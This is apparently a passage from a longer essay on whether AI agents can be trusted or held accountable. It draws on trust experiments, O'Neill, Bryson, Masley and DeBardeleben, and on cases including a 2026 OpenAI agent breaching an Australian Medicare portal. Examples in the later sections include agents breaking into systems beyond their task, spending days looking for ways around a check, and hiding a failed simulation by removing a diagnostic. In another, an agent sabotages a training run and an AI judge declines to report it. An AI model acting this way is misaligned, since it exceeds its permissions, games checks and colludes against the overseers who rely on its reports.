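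Assurance has a drawback if the directors ever want to leave the bookkeeper unsupervised, because they can learn little about her honesty from her good conduct under the threat of a sanction. In two laboratory experiments, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) similarly found that when a binding contract governed an exchange, people attributed the other party's cooperation to the contract rather than the person, which left trust little chance to develop. Trust developed better under non-binding agreements. Magee explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers* that someone who keeps an informal promise gives the other party grounds to infer good motives, because nobody can enforce the promise.

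Despite these results, a firm may still have good reason to use contracts, because a contract also tells each side what the other expects, which can prevent failures that come from misunderstanding. But when a contract makes misconduct pointless, good service under it doesn't show the firm whether the other side would have misbehaved without it.

That trade-off seems easier to accept with a machine. When a firm relaxes supervision, a good bookkeeper can show that she is honest, and she may also be pleased to be trusted. With a machine, the firm gets only the evidence of honesty, and it could get some of that more easily by staging opportunities to cheat.

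### O'Neill's complaint

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that some forms of accountability damage the trust they are supposed to restore. She had in mind the targets, audits and league tables that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities. These were meant to make professionals answer to the public, but she thought they made them answer instead to regulators and funders, who chose indicators because they were easy to measure. Professionals had to spend time recording their work instead of doing it, and had reason to pursue whatever raised the indicator. A patient who learns that a hospital has met its targets may wonder what it neglected in order to meet them.

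O'Neill favored a form of accountability she called intelligent accountability, in which professionals have some freedom to govern themselves and give an account of their work to independent people who know enough to judge it.

O'Neill's argument has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that bad indicators distort the work, which applies to machines at least as much as to doctors, as with the imagined taxi whose makers scored it on logged near misses. The second is that heavy control expresses distrust and makes people less willing to do a job well for its own sake. She offered this as a diagnosis of public life and did not measure it, but economists have tested something close to it.

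### Fines that backfire

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, paired strangers to play a game once for real money. Each started with 10 units. One, the investor, could send some of his units to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever he sent. The investor also named the amount he wanted back, and the trustee then returned as much or as little as she liked.

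In one version, the investor had no way to penalize the trustee. In the other, he could announce in advance that she would lose 4 units if she returned less than he had asked for. He could also decline to make the threat, and she would know he had declined.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened a fine | Investor declined to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average units sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
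| Share of tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's average final total | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened a fine ended up with less, on average, than the 10 units they began with. Those who could have threatened a fine but chose not to ended up with the most. They had also sent more, which might have encouraged trustees to be generous, but when Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still reduced what trustees returned by about 4.6 units.

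The harm came mostly from threats attached to greedy requests. Investors who asked for so much that they would finish richer than the trustee, and threatened a fine, got back 22 per cent of the tripled sum. Those who made equally greedy requests without a threat got about 60 per cent. When the request was fairer, the threat lowered returns only from 43 to about 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

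The fine was also too small to deter anyone. Investors who made the threat asked for about 14 units on average, so a selfish trustee would keep the 14 and pay the 4. Detection was certain (*p* = 1), but *S* was well below *g*. The experiment therefore shows that a sanction too small to deter can be worse than none, because it offends people who would have cooperated without stopping those who wouldn't. It doesn't show that a sanction large enough to meet the deterrence condition would backfire.

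The economist Samuel Bowles describes a similar result outside the laboratory. When day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, parents came late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the lateness continued. Bowles thinks the fine may have led parents to see lateness as something they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

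Investors don't seem to learn this easily. Fehr and Rockenbach ran the game again with 50 new pairs and showed the investors how trustees had behaved the first time. Even so, 34 of the 50 threatened a fine. Fehr and Rockenbach think people want to punish cheats, even if it costs them money.

### The cost of control

In *Distrust* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld studied control without punishment. An agent (here a person) received 120 units and decided how many to give to a principal, who got two units for each one given. The principal could first require a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the experiment.

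When the minimum was 5 or 10, most agents gave less under control than they would have given freely, and principals who used control earned less on average. If all agents were selfish, control would always help the principal, because they would give exactly the minimum when required to and nothing otherwise. With a minimum of 20, the gain from forcing selfish agents to give something roughly balanced the loss from the others. The reaction disappeared when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum. Agents apparently objected to the principal's decision to control them rather than to the minimum itself.

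This result isn't reliable enough to be good evidence for O'Neill. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 students in Jena and Trento, and got largely different results. Control put some agents off, but the effect was small and seldom outweighed what the principal gained.

Ploner and colleagues also gave their students the questionnaire from the original study, which asked how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. As in that study, the students said control would make them work less willingly, although it had made little difference to most of them in the game. When another 228 people played the same game for a flat fee, so that their choices cost them nothing, control did more harm than good. People seem to resent control more when showing their resentment costs them nothing. Ploner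 and colleagues attributed the original result to the particular people who took part.

This research suggests that sanctions and controls sometimes make people less willing to cooperate, especially if these measures look greedy or insulting, but the size of the effect varies a lot between groups. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* lists half a dozen studies from 2000 to 2008 in which devices for enforcing cooperation backfired, so the effect is probably not limited to one laboratory.

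This part of O'Neill's argument has much less force for machines, because a threat can only weaken goodwill that exists. If the payments agent has no goodwill, the firm can cap its payments and read every line of its log without offending it, so the firm has less reason to hold back than it would with a bookkeeper. However, language models learn from human writing, and a model might have picked up the human habit of working grudgingly for a suspicious boss. Testers could check this by giving a model the same job with and without a threat in the instructions.

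### Does having to explain improve judgement?

Accountability can also affect how well someone thinks, even if the only penalty is embarrassment. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the many experiments on this and asked when having to justify a judgement makes it less biased, makes no difference or makes things worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience but do not know its views, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

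Suppose a radiologist knows she will have to explain her reading of a scan to a senior colleague. If she knows he favours surgery in such cases, the easiest course is to lean towards it. If she has already told the patient that the shadow is harmless, she will look for reasons she was right. But if she hasn't committed herself and doesn't know what he thinks, she has to imagine the objections he might raise, and she may find a valid one.

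So answerability can make a person more reliable without a large sanction, provided she cares what the audience thinks of her reasoning. It isn't clear that it does the same for a machine. Lumbroso (2026) writes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". A language model trained on people's approval is in the same position as the radiologist who knows what her colleague wants to hear.

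### Agents that give and demand accounts

Lumbroso is concerned with explanations meant to win approval. In his example, a coding agent has to combine two conflicting versions of a program and reports that it kept the newer one. That report could be a true account of a sensible choice or a phrase that tends to stop people asking questions, and the wording would be the same either way. To tell which it is, a reviewer needs surrounding evidence, such as the fact that the older version still relied on something the programmers had removed.

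He proposes that, for every important choice, an agent should state the condition under which it would have chosen differently, in a form others can test. A taxi that reports "I took the long route because the bridge was closed" implies that it would have used the bridge if it had been open. An inspector can check this by rerunning the software with the bridge open. This resembles the test for whether an act was deliberate, except that here the taxi supplies the hypothesis.

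There is some evidence that people need this sort of help. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, but people were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency. Lumbroso illustrates his own proposal with episodes from his projects, which he does not present as controlled evidence. He would probably accept that a strategic agent could defeat the proposal by stating a condition that predicts its behaviour in every test and fails only on the payment it is trying to steal.

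Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for software agents to hold each other to account. Suppose a supplier's billing agent sends a firm an invoice for twice the usual amount. The firm's payments agent could demand an explanation, ask for the notice of the price rise, and then pay, refuse, or ask the supplier's agent to send such notices in advance. These steps follow the three phases that Cranefield and Oren take from research on public bodies, in which the actor gives information, the two sides debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement. Before any of this, each agent would have to work out which records to keep in case another agent asked for them, and when an explanation was worth demanding.

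They set out a research programme rather than a working system, and part of it relies on deterrence. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into the goals it must account for, to avoid sanctions. That holds if its designers gave it a score to maximise and the sanction lowers that score. It is less certain for a trained model, which may be pursuing something other than the score.

They also hope that agents will learn from one another's accounts, and this learning doesn't require sanctions. Once the firm's agent explains why the firm held up the supplier's invoice, the supplier's agent can attach the price notice to the next one, even if it has nothing to lose.

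## Does trust require accountability?

People who object to letting AI systems make decisions often share an image of a page from an old IBM training document. The page says that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it "must never make a management decision".

The page's origin is doubtful, because the evidence that IBM ever taught this is one picture and the word of the person who posted it. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traces the image to a Twitter user who posted it in February 2017 and said it came from internal training in 1979. The same user later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though this doesn't prove much, because branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website now quotes the sentence in Bonderud's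 *AI decision-making*, which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but Bonderud may have relied on the same image as everyone else.

The argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it does lack a premise. Nothing follows about what a computer may decide unless we add that only something we can hold accountable may make management decisions. The page gives no reason to believe this, and people who quote it could have any of three claims in mind:

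- The *conceptual* claim is that an attitude towards something unaccountable isn't trust.
- The *evidential* claim is that without accountability we lack good reason to expect good conduct.
- The *moral* claim is that we ought not to delegate a task if nobody can answer to the people it harms.

A director could accept some of these and reject others. She might say that she doesn't *trust* her firm's payments agent, since it is only software. She might still say that she has excellent evidence that it will pay the suppliers, and that she may let it do so because she will answer for any mistakes.

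### Trust in someone who will never have to explain

Several accounts of trust support the conceptual claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton thinks that trusting someone partly means treating him as a person who is responsible for what he does. Margaret Urban Walker adds that we hold him responsible by expecting him to act as he should. Ryan similarly requires that a trusted person be someone it is appropriate to blame.

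Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, describes trust as a relationship between peers in which one party doesn't know for certain what the other will do but believes the other's promises. She considers AI a set of techniques for developing software. Its only peers are other such techniques, which don't trust anything, so she concludes that nobody can trust AI.

Infants are a problem for the view that trust requires accountability. A baby is not her mother's peer, can't ask her for an explanation or penalize her, and doesn't know what a promise is. Yet Baier thinks a baby shows some trust by accepting milk, and would show distrust by refusing it as if it were poison. Baier also thinks adult trust would be hard to explain unless it grew from something innate, because trust is much easier to maintain than to start. If she is right, a theory of trust should not require abilities that babies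 lack, such as the ability to hold someone responsible.

A defender of the conceptual claim could reply that the mother is accountable, though not to the baby. Her relatives, a social worker or a court could demand an explanation, and in twenty years the child could too. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose a dying man asks a friend to burn a box of letters without reading them, and tells nobody else about them. After he dies, nobody will know to ask her what she did. He still trusted her, and she would betray him if she read them.

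So the conceptual claim is false if "accountable" means that someone can actually demand an explanation and impose consequences. The case of the letters is still consistent with a narrower requirement that the trustee be the kind of being that can owe someone good conduct, since the friend owed it to the dying man to leave the letters alone. Trust in God, which Baier compares with infant trust, also fits this requirement. Nobody can discipline God, but she notes that some believers curse him, which suggests that they hold him responsible.

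Ryan's argument depends only on the narrower requirement, so the counterexamples don't refute his view that people can't trust machines. But they make it harder to see how auditors or penalties could make such trust possible. If a payments agent can't owe anyone anything, closer supervision may make it safer to rely on, but it won't turn the firm's reliance into trust.

### When accountability is complete

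Too much accountability can also leave no room for trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, says that we don't need to trust where we have guarantees or proofs. Ryan uses a variant of the sexist-employer case, in which the employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He is fully accountable, but women who know his motive may rely on him without trusting him, so he can't betray them.

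Philosophers disagree about this employer. Walker counts fear of penalties among the motives a trustworthy person may have, provided he acts as he should. But even if Ryan is right, the example shows only that accountability isn't enough for trust, which may still require it.

O'Neill's complaint about targets and audits doesn't settle whether trust requires accountability either. She points out that reports of mistrust grew in Britain as targets and audits spread. But she also argues that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, since people who say they distrust companies still drink tap water when they could buy bottled. If she is right, those reports are weak evidence of how the audits affected trust.

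### Nothing to lose

Another worry is that, whatever we call the attitude, it is unwise to depend on something that has no reason to fear the consequences of its actions. Much of our confidence in strangers seems to rest on rules that somebody enforces. Schneier says that when he eats in a restaurant, he trusts the system of health codes rather than the cooks and waiters.

Bryson argues that legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. She thinks there is currently no way to build an AI system that the law would deter as it deters a human being. In *two minute statement on just ai*, Bryson (2021) adds that designers can easily make an artefact that ignores any penalty. A firm can assume that a bookkeeper it hires would hate to go to prison, but it can't assume anything similar about new software.

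The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* develops this into a theory of why people can trust each other. We can't see into other people's minds any better than into a machine's, but according to the essay, we can trust people because groups notice misconduct and push back against it. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people spent their own money to punish players who didn't cooperate, although they got nothing for it. Cooperation lasted while they could do this and collapsed when they couldn't. One betrayal can also outweigh a long record of honesty, while one failure does little damage to a reputation for ability.

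According to the essay, the pain of guilt and the fear of exclusion pressure people to behave without having to calculate what they might lose. An AI system has no such feelings and nothing at stake, so if its trained behaviour breaks down, there is no internal pressure to correct it. The essay offers this as a hypothesis and concludes that AI can't be trusted now, not that it never could be.

The hypothesis explains why people often behave well when they could probably get away with behaving badly, which the deterrence condition does not. But it may be stricter than necessary. A chess program protects its queen without feeling anything, so a system could presumably avoid a loss that it didn't feel. To predict what a system will do, we need to know whether the prospect of a loss changes its choices. The essay distinguishes this from having a stake in the human sense. That distinction is reasonable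 if the question is whether machines can belong to a moral community, but it seems less important to a firm that wants its suppliers paid.

The essay also mentions that we trust bridges and calculators, which have nothing to lose either. This isn't worrying, because they can't choose to harm anyone.

### Good conduct without sanctions

Even among people, we often have good reason to expect decent behaviour when sanctions are unlikely. One of Baier's examples is asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city. If he sends a tourist the wrong way for fun, she will probably never see him again. Most tourists are still right to ask, because they have met enough people to know that few would do this.

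O'Neill argues more generally that at some point we just have to trust. Auditors check accounts, examiners mark candidates and the police investigate crimes, but we can also ask whether they are trustworthy. If we had good reason to expect good conduct only from people whom a third party holds to account, we would need someone to hold the third party to account, then someone else to hold that person to account, and so on.

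The checks can form a circle, in which a regulator watches the auditors, journalists watch the regulator, and courts deal with journalists who lie. This is roughly how a decent society works. But the circle protects nobody if everyone in it is corrupt, and we rule that out by knowing something about the people involved, not by adding another inspector. So the evidential claim is false as a general rule.

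The claim that trust requires accountability is harder to dismiss when applied to machines. We have grounds to expect honesty from a stranger because we have long experience of human beings, including ourselves. We have much less experience of what an AI agent will do when it could gain by acting against us.

Bryson herself rejects the evidential claim for AI. She says we don't need to trust an AI system, because we can know how likely it is to do the task we gave it, "and only that task". This is plausible for a thoroughly tested system with a narrow job, but not for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which did much more than the task they had been given.

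So for machines the evidential claim has force only where they might deliberately act against us, since tests can deal with capability and reliability.

### Masley's surveillance state

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues that the sentence on the IBM page is silly and basically wrong. He agrees that nobody can socially punish a computer, but thinks punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour or less harm. We can watch computers constantly and rewrite them whenever they misbehave. An employer who filmed a worker at all times and performed neurosurgery on her after each mistake would probably get better results than one who reprimanded her. We would call that evil and totalitarian, but nobody objects when we do the equivalent to software.

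His main example is a self-driving Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers run over perhaps 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of these drivers leave before anyone can read the number plate, but a Waymo has its maker's name painted on it. Bad publicity costs the company money, and its engineers can change how the cars detect their surroundings. By contrast, someone who kills a person while driving drunk in Florida may eventually get his licence back.

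Some of this holds Waymo accountable rather than the car, because Waymo is the one that cares about bad publicity. Rewriting the car's software doesn't hold the car to account in Bovens's sense, because nobody asks it to justify anything. Masley might say that this is a dispute about a word, and that people who want fewer dead cats should prefer whichever method achieves that. He seems to be right about accidents.

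His argument is weaker against a system that might betray people deliberately, because the correction comes after the harm. Suppose that, without any correction, a fault would cause the same loss *n* times, and that engineers fix it for good after the first. The share of the total loss they prevent is

1 − 1/n

If a flaw in the taxi's software would have killed 100 cats, fixing it after the first death prevents 99 per cent of the harm. But if a payments agent would have emptied the firm's account only once, correcting the agent afterwards prevents none of the harm, because the money has already gone.

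Masley could point out that catching one machine can protect many firms. Suppose 1,000 firms use copies of the same agent, and each copy will eventually steal £50,000. If the copies would steal at different times, and the maker withdraws them all after the first theft, the total loss is £50,000 instead of £50 million. No human institution could correct 999 dishonest bookkeepers that quickly. But if every copy steals on the last day of the tax year, the maker can't withdraw them in time. Copies can also act together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

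The calculation assumes that somebody notices the first harm. A dead cat is easy to notice, but Baier warns that trust especially exposes people to harm they haven't noticed yet. We have to leave surgeons and plumbers some discretion in their work, and one who acts against our interests can pretend that it was an honest judgement. He may then keep our trust and the chance to harm us again. A booking assistant's bias towards sponsored hotels can be similarly hard to detect, since each recommendation might be a reasonable guess at what the user wants. If users detect one slanted recommendation in 200, they will receive about 200, on average, before anyone complains. Cameras don't help much when the harm they record looks like ordinary work.

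Punishment, like correction, often comes too late. A bookkeeper who empties the account has done the damage by the time she goes to prison, and O'Neill observes that deception and betrayal often work. But the bookkeeper knew beforehand that she could go to prison, and that threat might have stopped her, whereas the prospect of correction may make no difference to what a machine does.

Masley's best response would be to stress the surveillance more than the surgery, since an accountant who reviews every large payment can stop a theft before the money leaves. That plan is good, but it works only for thefts the accountant can recognise. Masley also lists AI risk among the good reasons to worry about computers having more control, so he may not have meant his argument to cover a machine that plans a betrayal.

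### Someone to answer for the harm

Suppose a housing association uses a program to decide which tenants to evict, and good evidence shows that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. A tenant who has never missed a payment receives an eviction notice. When she asks why, the staff say the program decided, and the program's makers say the association chose to use it. This seems wrong even if the error rate is low, because she loses her home without an explanation or any way to get the decision reversed.

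Bryson gives the best-known version of the moral claim. She argues that when a system that uses AI does damage, we need to know that we can hold the people who made, own or operate it to account. Otherwise, malicious people will escape liability by blaming the software's autonomy or consciousness. For the same reason, she opposes making AI systems legal persons, which she calls "the ultimate shell company". A dishonest landlord could set up such a "person", use it to evict tenants, and leave them to sue something that has no assets and doesn't care what happens to it.

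This argument, unlike the sentence on the IBM page, doesn't require the machine itself to be accountable. Suppose a council has more applicants than places at a school and uses a lottery machine to choose among them. Nobody can hold the machine accountable, but parents can ask the council why it chose a lottery and whether the draw was fair, and can get a rigged draw overturned. If that is acceptable, a decision can come from something unaccountable as long as somebody answers for using it, so the IBM page's conclusion doesn't follow from the moral claim.

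Another objection, from a reader of Masley's post, is that the only thing we can't do to an AI system is punish it in a way that hurts, and that it would be strange to care more about that than about saving lives. This is a convincing argument against taking revenge on software. But the tenant needs an explanation, a way to challenge the decision, and her home back, none of which requires the program to suffer.

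The objection is stronger when safety and accountability conflict. Imagine a city where human drivers kill ten people a year and courts can hold each driver accountable. Driverless taxis would kill two people a year, but nobody would answer for those deaths. It is hard to believe that the city should keep the human drivers. The families of the two victims would have a real complaint, but eight fewer people would die each year. So the moral claim can't be an absolute rule.

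In practice the city would rarely face this choice, because it could license the taxis on condition that the company answers for them. Bryson wrote in 2018 that after every death caused by a driverless car, the world had known within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. Another of Masley's readers doubts that AI systems can explain themselves this way, and suggests that a system's account of its own decision would be a plausible story unrelated to the actual computation. That is a reason to prefer sensor records to the system's own account, though it may be much harder to learn from records why a language model recommended an eviction. Bryson responds to complaints about complexity by arguing that we have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to understand than any software.

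The moral claim therefore holds as a strong presumption. Those who delegate a task that could seriously harm other people should make sure that some person or organisation is accountable to those people, unless insisting on this would do them much more harm than good. The presumption doesn't cover every use of a machine. A traveller who lets an assistant that no one is accountable for book her holiday may be unwise, but she wrongs nobody if only she stands to lose. Unlike the traveller, the tenant never agreed to depend on the program.

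### Which decisions are "management decisions"?

A program that draws up the holiday rota makes a management decision in the ordinary sense. If it schedules someone to work two Christmases in a row, she will notice, her manager can change the rota and apologise, and the makers can fix the fault before next year. Neither the evidential nor the moral claim gives the firm much reason to forbid the program.

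Dismissing an employee is different because the harm is serious, it falls on someone who didn't choose the program, and a bad reason for the decision could easily look like an honest judgement of her work. Here the moral claim requires a manager who can explain the dismissal and reverse it. If all he can say is that the computer chose her, he is in no better position than the housing association's staff.

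Paying an invoice, on the other hand, is clerical work, not a management decision, so the rule on the IBM page would allow a computer to do it unsupervised. But a payments agent with access to the whole account could ruin the firm in one transfer. A director who promised to answer for that transfer would satisfy the moral claim, but her promise would give the agent no reason to behave and might not bring the money back. The evidential claim still holds for this task, and the firm needs a limit on what the agent can send.

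## Can people answer for a machine, or can a machine be made to answer?

A director who promises to answer for her firm's payments agent may lose her job over payments she didn't choose. One improvement is to build her responsibility into the conditions the agent works under, so that it takes effect before the money leaves. Another is for the law to give the agent something of its own to lose.

### Consequences that fall on someone else

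DeBardeleben uses the term *accountability asymmetry* for the mismatch between who acts and who suffers for it. A human operator makes decisions knowing that a bad one could damage her own future. When software decides badly, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it. They can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but he calls this engineering feedback, because the software had no career or reputation to protect when it acted.

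His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. If the run failed because the simulated physics was unstable, the agent could make it finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reports the instability, and the scientists might never learn that the results are worthless. A human scientist could take the same shortcut, but she would know that she might be held responsible for it. Training or a monitor might stop the agent, but then the pressure comes from the people who set it up, not from anything the agent stands to lose. Better foresight wouldn't necessarily help, since an agent that can predict that a looser tolerance will hide the problem may choose it for that reason.

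He concludes that trust should attach to the whole arrangement around the system, and he calls this *structural trust*. He defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once someone has assessed and limited the risk. In practice, the agent has only the authority its task needs, people can see and reverse what it does, and no component is the only reviewer of an action it proposes. For the simulation, one component could propose a change and another could examine it alongside the diagnostic evidence. Sensitive changes would wait for approval, and the agent would run the rest in a confined workspace. An auditor would later read the whole sequence of changes, since an agent's authority can grow through small steps that each look reasonable.

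The controls should match what the system can change and how hard the change is to undo. A program that only summarises logs needs very few controls. DeBardeleben thinks a modest model in a confined workspace may be safer than a stronger one with direct access to the machine.

How much a reviewer helps depends on how different it is from the agent. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful change in one job in 100, and a reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a harmful change gets through in one job in 1,000. But if the reviewer shares a blind spot with the agent that makes it miss half of the harmful changes, and it still misses one in ten of the rest, it misses 55 per cent overall, and harmful changes get through in more than five jobs in 1,000. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot would barely help. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic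 in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge that read the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

### What about autopilots?

An obvious objection is that this problem has long had a solution. When an autopilot or a medical device fails, we hold the people and organisations that design and use it responsible, not the device itself, and we could do the same with AI agents.

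DeBardeleben says this is partly right and that his argument depends on it. He doesn't want to make the model a legal person or move blame away from the company that deploys it. His reservation is that liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but affects the agent only through what the company did beforehand. If the company did nothing, liability determines who pays for the failure but not whether it happens.

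Aviation seems to support both sides. We can leave an autopilot unaccountable because the people who answer for it have put in place tests, procedures and a crew who can take over, which is roughly what DeBardeleben asks for. He concedes that his controls are mostly ordinary operational safety. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face, unlike an autopilot, spent days looking for ways around a check. Controls designed to catch malfunctions may not be enough for such agents, and DeBardeleben accepts that a capable enough system might learn to manipulate its reviewers.

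### When nobody is to blame

Holding people responsible is harder when none of them did anything wrong. Andreas Matthias gave this problem its usual name, the *responsibility gap*, in 2004. We normally blame someone for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can act in ways its makers could not have predicted and its operators cannot control. We then have to either give up such machines or accept harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for.

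Suppose a driverless taxi learns from its passengers' ratings that people like smooth rides. Over several months it starts driving closer to the kerb, where it brakes less, and eventually it hits a cyclist. The makers tested it as thoroughly as anyone knew how, the taxi company followed the manual, and the cyclist was riding carefully.

One reply is that the makers knew the machine would do something they hadn't predicted. Someone who keeps a tiger can't say which visitor it will bite, but she chose to keep it. This shows that the makers should answer for taking the risk, but not that they were wrong to take it. If the taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, releasing them may have been the right decision, and then it is hard to see what anyone should blame the makers for.

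Another reply is that people already cause harm without being at fault. A careful driver can hit a child who runs out from behind a van, and we call it a terrible accident without looking for someone to blame. That seems right about the cyclist too, but it is less satisfying if the taxi had estimated that overtaking was dangerous and overtook anyway, because then somebody or something chose to put the cyclist at risk.

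The best reply is probably that blame is only part of what we want. The cyclist needs money for her treatment, an explanation, and some assurance that the taxis will stop doing this. The makers can owe her all three even if nobody is to blame.

The gap is also narrower than it sounds, because people decide how much control to give up. The makers could have limited how far the taxi's driving could drift before an engineer looked at it. If they could have foreseen the need for such a limit and left it out to save money, we can blame them in the ordinary way.

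Finding the responsible person is a separate problem, and it may be the more common one. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a householder who lets an AI assistant improve her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change. Somebody may well have been careless or malicious, but the householder can't find out who.

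### Accountability sinks

Organisations can also create such gaps without clever technology. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls an arrangement that does this an *accountability sink*. In a passage quoted in Working Library's essay *Accountability sinks*, he says a sink has to "break a link", so that what happens to the people affected by a decision no longer influences the system that made it. The essay gives its own example of a hotel company whose managers cut the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find her room isn't ready. The clerk can offer her a voucher but not a room, and she has no way to tell the managers who caused the problem.

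The housing association that blamed its eviction program was using the program as a sink, and a rule book would have worked almost as well. A sink can have an innocent explanation, since no manager could listen to every guest. But it cuts off feedback to the people who could fix the problem, which a responsibility gap can leave intact. A hotel manager who is entirely to blame may never hear about the guest, whereas the taxi's makers will hear about the cyclist and can fix the software, even if they are blameless.

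A common remedy for machine decisions is to have a person approve each one, but Davies gives a reason to doubt that this works. The blog 250bpm quotes his discussion of workers who obeyed an order to dispose of live animals, and whose decision was afterwards described as an "assessment mistake". Davies thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth. An accountant who approves several hundred of the payments agent's transfers a week is in much the same position. If the firm gives him two seconds for each transfer and complains when he delays one, his approval mainly gives the firm somebody to blame.

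### A refund and an injury

Courts can decide who pays for a machine's mistake without settling the philosophical debate about the responsibility gap. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

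The tribunal didn't have to find an employee who had made a mistake or learn why the chatbot gave that answer. This is a good way to settle a claim, but it gives the airline little reason to improve the chatbot. About C$650 of the C$812 was the discount he should have received. If only one misled customer in fifty went to a tribunal, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$16 on average and save it C$650. Bad publicity presumably worried the airline more than the award.

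The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, because it doesn't require carelessness. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products, including software, that reach the market after that date. The injured cyclist would have to show that the taxi was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused her injury. If the technology makes that too hard to prove, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. Under the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which addresses Matthias's problem almost directly.

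A maker can still avoid liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded that defence. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to their property and loss of their data, but not for purely financial loss. So the cyclist could claim, but a passenger whose taxi took a longer route to add £8 to her fare could not, nor could the small firm whose payments agent sent £10,000 to the wrong account. They would need to rely on a contract or some other law. Deliberate betrayal by software will often cause only financial loss, since a booking assistant or a payments agent can cost its user a lot of money without injuring anyone.

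### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data from it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where government staff found the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

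OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Only the first delay looks like a responsibility gap, because the company could say it didn't know. During the second, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have reported it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had to explain this to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that they should have gone to ministers. He also said that the company now monitors models in real time during training and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public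 glare* adds that he apologised, that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that its head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

By Bovens's definition, this was accountability of a kind, with OpenAI as the actor and the inquiry as the forum. The agent took no part, and nobody seems to have thought it should. The consequences for OpenAI were mild, though. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that reporting such breaches was up to them. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that no current law was broken, but this is less certain. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's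 Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no current law.

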